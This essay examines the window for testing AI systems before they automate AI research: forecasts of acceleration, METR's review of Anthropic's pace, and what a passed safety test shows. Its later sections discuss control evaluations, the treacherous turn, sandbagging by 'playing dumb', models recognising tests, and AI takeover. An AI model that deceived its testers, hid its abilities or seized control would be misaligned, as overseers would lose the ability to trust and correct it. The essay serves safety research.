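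Proponents of the short window accept much of this. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Chan and colleagues list hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as reasons an intelligence explosion might slow down or never occur. But two of the researchers behind the economic models write for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

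### Whether the feedback sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI built by combining the results of many tests.

In their rough calculation, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so doubling research effort produces about one doubling of efficiency. That raises a model's score on the index by about 4.5 points. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point has to make research roughly 15% more productive.

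The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The conclusion that the feedback does not yet sustain itself is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. Other corrections would strengthen the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Research effort has also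 probably grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even if the average is right, it covers a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal, so the latest points may be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

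Their result is compatible with the five-week figure in the September paper because Cunningham and colleagues examine research in which people still do much of the work, while Chan and colleagues consider what would follow if AI did all of it. The two groups do disagree about the returns to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 1 and Chan and colleagues at 1.2 to 1.9. At exactly 1, fully automated progress would keep a steady pace, while anywhere in the higher range it would speed up. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their estimates are, so their figure does not rule out a value slightly above or below 1. CSET also judges existing evidence insufficient for forecasting the path of automated AI research.

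The testing window also includes the time before full automation, and forecasts of how long that time will last vary widely. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025 METR asked experts and experienced forecasters about a different milestone, whether effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median forecaster at 8%.

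If r is well above 1 and chips are not a serious constraint, there may be too few months after full automation for a careful series of experiments. If r is near 1 or below, or chips are scarce, there may be years to run them. A developer can't find out which is true by waiting for full automation, so it makes sense to run the most important experiments before then.

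## Measuring how close AI systems are to improving themselves

A developer that wants to finish its most important experiments before full automation needs to know roughly how far off full automation is. Nothing measures this directly, so researchers measure what AI systems can do, how fast new models improve, how much AI speeds up the work of the people building it, and how much of that work it does alone. These measures can lead to very different estimates at the same company in the same month.

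### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. Once models solve nearly all of the tasks, the score can't rise much further, which is one reason to combine many benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply, and compared how well each predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

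Benchmark scores can't show why progress sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for a burst of progress around the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic may simply have built a much larger model, since Mythos costs about five times as much, and so reached some abilities earlier than it otherwise would have. Or AI may have let Anthropic's researchers work three times as fast, which would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd thought a feedback loop was an unlikely explanation, but the scores would look the same in both cases.

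METR's time horizon converts scores into the length of task that a model can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 90% of the time on tasks a ninth as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't be left alone with a 12-hour job.

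Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Between the last two models, the horizon doubled three times, or once every four months, compared with once every seven months in the earlier trend.

METR's tasks are now too short for the strongest models. METR considers any time horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Research projects take days or weeks, so METR can no longer measure the strongest models precisely just as they approach the tasks that matter most for automating research.

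The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change it. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

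The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that by March 2026 the 50% horizon on easy-to-check software tasks was between a month and several years. For example, Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely by itself. The 90% horizon on the same tasks was probably much shorter. Much of AI research is harder to check than a compiler, so a long horizon on easy-to-check tasks doesn't show that research is nearly automated.

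### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The companies that do AI research hold the most direct evidence about its pace. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to prepare METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. They saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and records of training, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

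The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

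Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for the model code-named Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. So Anthropic probably finished training two new models while METR was assessing its pace.

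The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but the internal models do not fit that pattern. Outsiders could not see this from the models available to them.

Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagree among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They find a marked speed-up surprising because progress usually meets diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to speed it up.

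METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, this suggests that without AI it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning: new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but they can't explain why it has lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the argument for the 80% figure, so the public can't examine that part.

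The most dramatic numbers came from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. People who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust any estimate of research speed that relies on such answers.

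METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months. It found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But it says it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

### Objections to the factor of two

AECI consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and AI may be improving faster on these than on others. METR accepts that this could make its estimate too high, and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. It adds that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects, so the estimate could also be too low. The bias towards easily graded tasks doesn't explain the acceleration, because AECI was just as biased before October 2025.

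METR notes that its estimate might also be too high because of the period it used for comparison. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, a return to ordinary progress would look like an acceleration. This objection is stronger than the one about grading because it affects the ratio directly. For example, if the earlier pace was a quarter below normal, a measured factor of 1.9 would represent only about 1.4 times the normal pace. However, METR also notes signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which an average over a whole year would understate.

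METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute did grow, but steady growth was already part of the earlier trend, so only faster growth could explain a change of pace. The finding covers only training, so compute used for experiments and for running AI assistants might still have contributed. But if AI is doing the research, the compute that runs it is part of how AI speeds up the work, not a rival explanation.

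The objection about redactions is harder to answer. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

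ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. His argument for the redactions is reasonable for training methods but weaker for results such as the change in a growth rate, because a competitor would learn much less from them about how to achieve the same results.

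Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a complaint that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic is giving six METR staff the kind of access employees have, but companies still decide which evaluators to admit. This dependence would normally push an evaluator towards findings that suit the company. In this case, METR's finding was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public statements, which is some evidence of independence, although the incentive remains.

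Even if the factor of two is right, it doesn't show that AI progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. He breaks the feedback into three steps: better models add research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first step now looks much stronger to him, but the second only slightly stronger, because experiments could still run short of computing power later. On the third, he notes that part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

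Davidson also argues that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up, but doubt that AI caused it, must still raise an estimate somewhere in the loop. If the extra speed didn't come from extra AI labour, then the existing effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third step instead.

### Surveys, trials and counts of code

Better surveys can fix some of the faults in the Slack polls. In a May survey of people who use AI tools at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes with AI. Value is how much more people get done of what they, their team or their managers would care about. Speed rises more than value when AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher who produces ten extra charts in an afternoon has gained a lot of speed but perhaps very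 little value. A measure of speed can also miss gains when AI lets people take on more valuable tasks.

Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports. METR has run trials in which each of a software developer's tasks is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so any difference in working time should be due to AI. This design has become less reliable as AI has improved. METR (2026) reported in a February update that some developers now avoid taking part, or hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, because they don't want to work without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. The trials therefore probably give a lower bound on how much AI speeds up developers, and the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, whose gains are of most interest.

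Companies can also measure how much code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's overall output, if a line of code is as useful as it used to be and standard economic assumptions hold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

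An eightfold increase in code can mean a much smaller increase in research. Suppose that research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones, but AI can write long programs where a person would have written short ones. If half the extra code added nothing, the amount of useful code would be 4.5 times what it was, and research output would be only about 2.1 times what it was.

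### Counting the work that AI systems do

Automation can also be measured by the share of real research work that AI systems complete. OpenAI reportedly estimated in November 2026 that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The estimated rate doubled in seven months, but the agents would still fail more than half of these tasks. By contrast, METR's formula with β equal to 1 gives a model with a 12-hour horizon an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ.

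In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work.

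This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because OpenAI's figures are evidence of how far AI is from replacing researchers, while METR estimated how much it helps them. A company can double its pace with AI systems that fail half the time when they work alone, if its staff notice the failures and use the successes. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail of this kind than OpenAI, so outsiders can't compare the two companies properly.

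Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026 the company put this at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast, well short of METR's factor of two. The figures differ partly because Anthropic's measure leaves out AI assistance with work that people still lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI has sped up research mainly through such assistance.

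The index has two obvious weaknesses. Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Extrapolating from the index is also risky. thezvi quotes Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures passes 50% in early 2027 but doesn't reach 100% until early 2028. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to hand over.

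Companies could supplement these figures by tracking how much of their research spending goes on capital, such as chips, rather than on people, and how researchers divide their time. If people stopped writing code and spent their days reviewing the work of AI systems, automation would be well advanced regardless of benchmark results. Companies could also count incidents in which AI systems subverted the intentions of the people in charge, to see whether supervision was keeping up. Data on spending and working time reveal little about how to train a model, so companies would have less reason to redact them.

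### Checking a company's own account

Anthropic has twice in 2026 published an argument about the risks from automated research and had METR review it. In the first, published in February, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

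In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that this argument was inadequate. It said the survey was too small and poorly framed, and its answer options were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, but dropped this complaint in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a later version of the report. Most importantly for the testing window, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

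METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Anthropic's conclusion was right but inadequately supported, and METR could confirm it only with evidence that emerged after the model's release.

Anthropic plans to have stronger precautions in place by the time two years of progress are being made in one. Its second argument, in August, dealt with a speedup closer to that threshold. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true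 figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. It adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date.

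### Whether the window can be measured

One reader of the 2014 proposal objected that nobody could build an alarm that goes off at a chosen level of intelligence. None of the measures described here would work as such an alarm. They give different results for how capable AI systems are, and the best estimate of Anthropic's current pace ranges from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace.

A developer can check whether its testing is keeping up by comparing how often important changes arrive with how long its tests take, and it has records of both. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October, a month or two apart. If each model took six weeks to test, a developer would barely keep up. Some of these models may be minor updates, but Anthropic can tell which.

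Who can measure something, and how soon, varies a great deal:

| What to measure | Who can measure it now | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of released models | Anyone with access to the model | Months after training; Model 2 was still unreleased more than three months later |
| Share of research that AI leads | The company | About a month before Anthropic published its August figure |
| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | The company, and evaluators it invites | Up to a year of scores to establish a change |
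| How much of the pace is due to AI | The same people, as a rough judgement | Eleven weeks of work by METR |

The delay in measuring pace is the most serious problem. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is based on about a year of scores after October 2025. With fewer models, a real change would have been harder to distinguish from chance. The delay is tolerable if AI research speeds up gradually. But if returns to research were as high as in the fastest case described earlier, the window could close within six months of full automation, before a chart of past scores clearly showed the change.

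The objection therefore holds for outsiders, who learn of important models months late and see little of the evidence. It is much weaker for developers, who can test each internal model as soon as training ends and record every month how much work AI does without help. Those figures will still be imprecise, but a developer that waits for an exact one may get it too late for testing, so it is safer to plan for the fast end of the range of estimates.

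## What a passed test shows

A system may pass all of the developer's most important experiments before the testing window closes. How reassuring this is depends on whether the experiments tested what the system can do or what it chooses to do, and on how an unsafe system would have behaved in the same tests.

### Safety through inability

For several years, AI companies mostly argued that their models were safe because they couldn't do serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this an inability argument. The strict form of the argument is that the system would fail at the dangerous tasks even if nobody tried to stop it. If so, the system's aims don't matter, and a capability test is enough.

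*Safety Cases* (2024), which is about structured arguments that an AI system is safe to use, sets out how developers can support such a claim:

1. A red team, a group of people who look for ways to cause harm with the system, lists strategies that users or the system itself could follow.
2. The team designs stand-in tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real strategies.
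3. Developers train the model specifically to do these tasks, and it still fails.

The training in the third step is meant to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The argument works only if this training is reliable and the red team is about as inventive as the users and the AI. The system must also remain incapable after any later changes, which is a strong assumption for a system that might modify itself.

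The inability argument, that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, gets weaker as models pass more capability tests. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how quickly models were passing them. Models had matched human performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. Lab-Bench, a test of biological skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% of human experts with internet access. Low scores had been the main reason to think models were harmless. A high score removes that reason but doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that inability arguments would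 fail within a year.

The argument held somewhat longer for automated AI research, until Anthropic's models plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that, in general, inability would support only the early arguments for safety.

Safety tests done before an AI system can modify its own code are hard to time, because a system too weak to do harm is a poor guide to how a much stronger one will behave. The systems most worth testing are therefore those capable of doing harm.

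Developers can fall back on a narrower claim, that the system can't do harm while their safeguards are in place. They check this with control evaluations, which assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards. A red team works out strategies the model might use, and the test shows whether the model could carry them out. Transformer reports that Shlegeris compares this approach to that of banks, which expect a few tellers to be dishonest and make it hard for them to steal. A pass doesn't require anyone to trust the model, but it applies only to the safeguards tested, and only if the model can't think of a better strategy than the red team did.

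*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Its example supports this claim with training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests in the situations tested. But refusing a request doesn't show that the model is unable to carry it out, and the model might comply in a situation nobody tested. Developers who rely on refusals need evidence about the model's disposition.

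### Counting clean trials

A disposition test usually consists of many trials, each of which gives the system a chance to misbehave. Suppose the system has a fixed probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n, the probability of n trials without a failure, equals 0.05. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of trials would come out clean.

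After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a thousand, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million. A computer can run that many if each trial is a short question, but not if each is a research project that takes a day.

Real trials are rarely independent. Testers may produce 3,000 trials by rewording ten basic situations 300 times each. If the system reacts to each situation the same way regardless of wording, they have effectively run about ten trials. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

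The trials may also differ from real use. Suppose a system misbehaves only in a situation that arises once in 100,000 uses. Even if testers draw their 3,000 trials at random from real use, they have only a 3% chance of including it, while a million uses would include it about ten times. Some situations may never arise in testing, such as a real opportunity to change the training code for the next model with no one watching, and more trials won't help with those.

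### What a pass does to the probability that a system is unsafe

The 3/n rule suits failures that happen more or less by accident. But a developer may also worry that a system has bad aims and would act on them if it got the chance. The developer then needs to know the probability that the system is unsafe given that it passed.

Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that a system is unsafe. The test catches 60% of unsafe systems, and safe systems always pass. Out of 100 such systems, 20 are unsafe. The test catches 12 of these and misses 8, so 88 systems pass in all, and 8 of the 88 are unsafe. As a formula,

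P(unsafe | pass) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

The pass therefore lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 9%. If every unsafe system would also pass, all 100 systems pass and 20 of them are unsafe, so the probability stays at 20%. The table gives the results for other tests and for a more pessimistic developer.

| Share of unsafe systems that the test catches | Probability after a pass, if 20% before | Probability after a pass, if 50% before |
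|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% |

People who disagreed before a mediocre test will still disagree after it. A much better test brings them closer together.

Several mediocre tests can provide as much evidence as one good test, but only if they miss different systems. If a system has a 20% probability of being unsafe before testing, passing four independent tests that each catch 60% of unsafe systems would lower that probability to below 1%. If all four tests miss the same systems, passing them would lower it only to 9%, the same as passing one.

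Passing a test can slightly raise the probability that a system is unsafe. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe before the test. If safe systems fail a tenth of the time by mistake, while unsafe systems deliberately pass every time, a pass raises that chance to nearly 22%.

How much a passed test shows depends on the share of unsafe systems that the test catches. Developers can't measure this share directly because they don't know which of their systems are unsafe.

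### The treacherous turn

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason tests might miss almost all of the unsafe systems that matter most. While an AI system is weak, people can switch it off or change its aims. A system that understands this and has different aims from theirs will do best by cooperating. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it no longer has that reason to cooperate and can pursue its own aims. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

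Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, distinguishes two ways a system could deceive its testers. It could play nice, showing all its abilities but using them only in ways people like. Or it could play dumb, hiding some of its abilities so that nobody becomes alarmed. Playing dumb would spoil tests of disposition and also tests of capability, including those developers use to judge how close AI is to automating research. Bostrom thought people might briefly be able to notice when a system first thinks of deceiving them, but he expected a capable system to hide the evidence quickly.

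A treacherous turn doesn't always require deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system has the goal of making people smile. While it can only talk, its best method might be to tell jokes. With much greater powers, it might find that paralysing people's facial muscles into smiles works better. Tests of the early system would have accurately shown how it pursued its goal with the options it had then.

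In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn, but he saw no reason to think it especially likely. He argued that people will design and teach the first advanced AI systems, so those systems won't be random picks from all possible minds. He suggested experiments on AI systems below human level to find out when treacherous turns happen and whether a system's relationship with its makers affects the risk. The testing window is meant to allow experiments of this kind.

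Goertzel also gave a reason for optimism, which he called the Value Learning Thesis. He had already proposed it when he wrote *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), and he set it out more formally in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. The thesis is that an AI system will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through interaction and experience while its intelligence grows towards the human level. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on LessWrong, quotes his reasoning that having human values is much easier than faking them for a system with limited resources, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated.

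In Goertzel's scenario, which some people call the "sordid stumble", an AI system with bad values would give itself away before it learned to deceive people well, much as children lie badly at first.

If AI systems improve gradually, it is plausible that one with bad values will reveal them while it is still too clumsy to hide them. This protects people only if someone notices during that period and developers then correct the values. Very fast improvement shortens the period, which makes noticing less likely. If developers only train the system until the warning signs disappear, it may keep the same values and show them less.

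Goertzel's point about the effort of lying is also weaker than it first appears, because a system that pretends only during rare, easily recognised tests avoids most of the effort of constant pretence. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025) that current models sometimes recognise tests. Models may behave differently when they do. A language model is also trained on many accounts of people lying and hiding their intentions, so it may not need much clumsy practice at deception. A clean record is therefore more convincing if developers also watched the system's earlier versions closely and can explain the failures they saw.

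### Whether good behaviour can ever count as evidence

Danaher, a legal scholar, raises a different objection to the treacherous turn, comparing it to a reply that some religious believers make to the problem of evil. Critics of religion argue that some suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a good God would not allow that. "Sceptical theists" answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so the fact that suffering seems pointless to people is little evidence that it is. Similarly, critics of Bostrom argue that an AI system that behaves well in test after test is probably benevolent, and Bostrom answers that the system may have long-term plans that people can't see.

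Danaher points out that if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be very intelligent and biding its time. He thinks people could draw two opposite conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd, because it resembles David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is, in which case people ought to stop AI research altogether. Danaher finds some reason to prefer the second conclusion, since behaviour in an artificial test environment is a narrow basis for judging a system's ultimate intentions.

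Danaher is right that a test catches nothing if every unsafe system is certain to pass it, and that nobody should assume this is true of every system and every test. There is no need to suspect Watson, because there is good evidence that it cannot plan a long deception. This is also an argument from inability, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* treats inability to scheme separately from inability to do harm.

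The comparison with Hume fails for more capable systems because the sun has no motive for rising. A system that can plan, knows that people are testing it and has lasting aims of its own would have a reason to win the testers' trust by behaving well, whether or not it was safe.

Good behaviour in a test is easiest to trust when the system can't plan a deception, but such a system is also the least similar to later ones. The most useful test subjects may be systems that have only just become able to deceive, and developers may have such systems only briefly.

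### Before and after a system could take over

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument that doesn't depend on deception. They divide AI development into the period before an AI system could kill everyone if it wanted to and the period after. Tests that might fail are safe to run only in the first period, but their results have to hold in the second.

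They give the example of considering a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or refuse him the real job. Bob doesn't face the choice that matters, which is whether to use an army against parliament.

Testers might try to make a weak AI system believe that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests a system stupid enough to fall for the trick. Telling a system that it has a powerful weapon is also different from the system building one and understanding it in detail.

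They also think that reading the system's internal state would not settle the matter. To conclude that a state observed in the laboratory matches the system's state during a real takeover, researchers need a theory of how its mind works and a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, especially if the system builds successors with different internals. No one can fully test these theories before the real case arises.

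The problem has been compared to relying on Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for a long time. The signs that it would fail at very high speeds were tiny, such as a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Someone planning to send cargo to another star at close to the speed of light would have had a great deal of evidence for Newton's theory, but it would have given the wrong answer at that speed.

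Yudkowsky and Soares are right that however much a system is tested, the last step is still from a tested case to an untested one. Passing a test doesn't prove much about that step. Testing is still useful because a failure can rule out a system or a training method, in the same way that stealing from the town treasury would rule out Bob as dictator.

Another reason to increase capability in small steps is that they would provide more information than one trial in the town. People could see whether Bob's behavior changes as he goes from mayor to governor. If it got worse with each promotion, that would be a strong reason to stop. If it didn't, people would have better evidence than the town trial alone gave them, although the presidency would still be new to him.

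Developers can also try never to give an AI system the opportunity to take over. The outcome then doesn't depend on a single first attempt, but the restrictions have to work every time.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that researchers should not rush ahead. This conclusion also depends on the claim that current theories of AI are too weak to predict what will happen under new conditions. They accept that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they understand a system very well. Their example of Mercury also suggests how to read test results. One unexplained failure in 3,000 trials may matter more than the 2,999 passes, because it may be the first sign that the developers' theory is wrong.

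### Testing in simulated worlds

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed building AI systems in simulated worlds first, so that people could see how they behave before letting them affect the real one. A system that takes the simulation for the whole of reality doesn't know it is being tested, so it has no reason to deceive its testers. The simulation could also include opportunities that would be too dangerous to offer in reality, such as control of an army.

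The designers could leave out computers, programming and any mention of AI to keep the system from suspecting what it is. But a system that has never come across programming has had no chance to rewrite its code, remove a restriction or build a successor. Its good behaviour is therefore little evidence of how it will act once it can program, which is what people need to know before they let it modify itself.

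A system that has really learned to do what people want may still want to do it after learning to program, but relying on this assumes what the test was supposed to find out. Testers could instead give the simulated world a substitute for programming, such as a form of magic in which spells combine like instructions, and observe something like self-modification. However, an intelligent system might work out from the magic that it is a program too.

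It makes sense to test a system first in the simpler world, where it can't write programs. If a training method produces a system that behaves badly even there, developers can reject the method without taking the greater risk. If the system behaves well, they can go on to a world with programming, but they still don't know how the system will use the ability to program.

Language models are poorly suited to Chalmers's plan because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about computers and some of it about AI. Following the plan would require training a new model without that material, and the model would lose many of the abilities that make current models useful. Developers instead use small simulations, such as a sandbox with invented files and messages. These can test self-modification because the model already knows what software is, but they lack most of the secrecy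 that made Chalmers's idea attractive.

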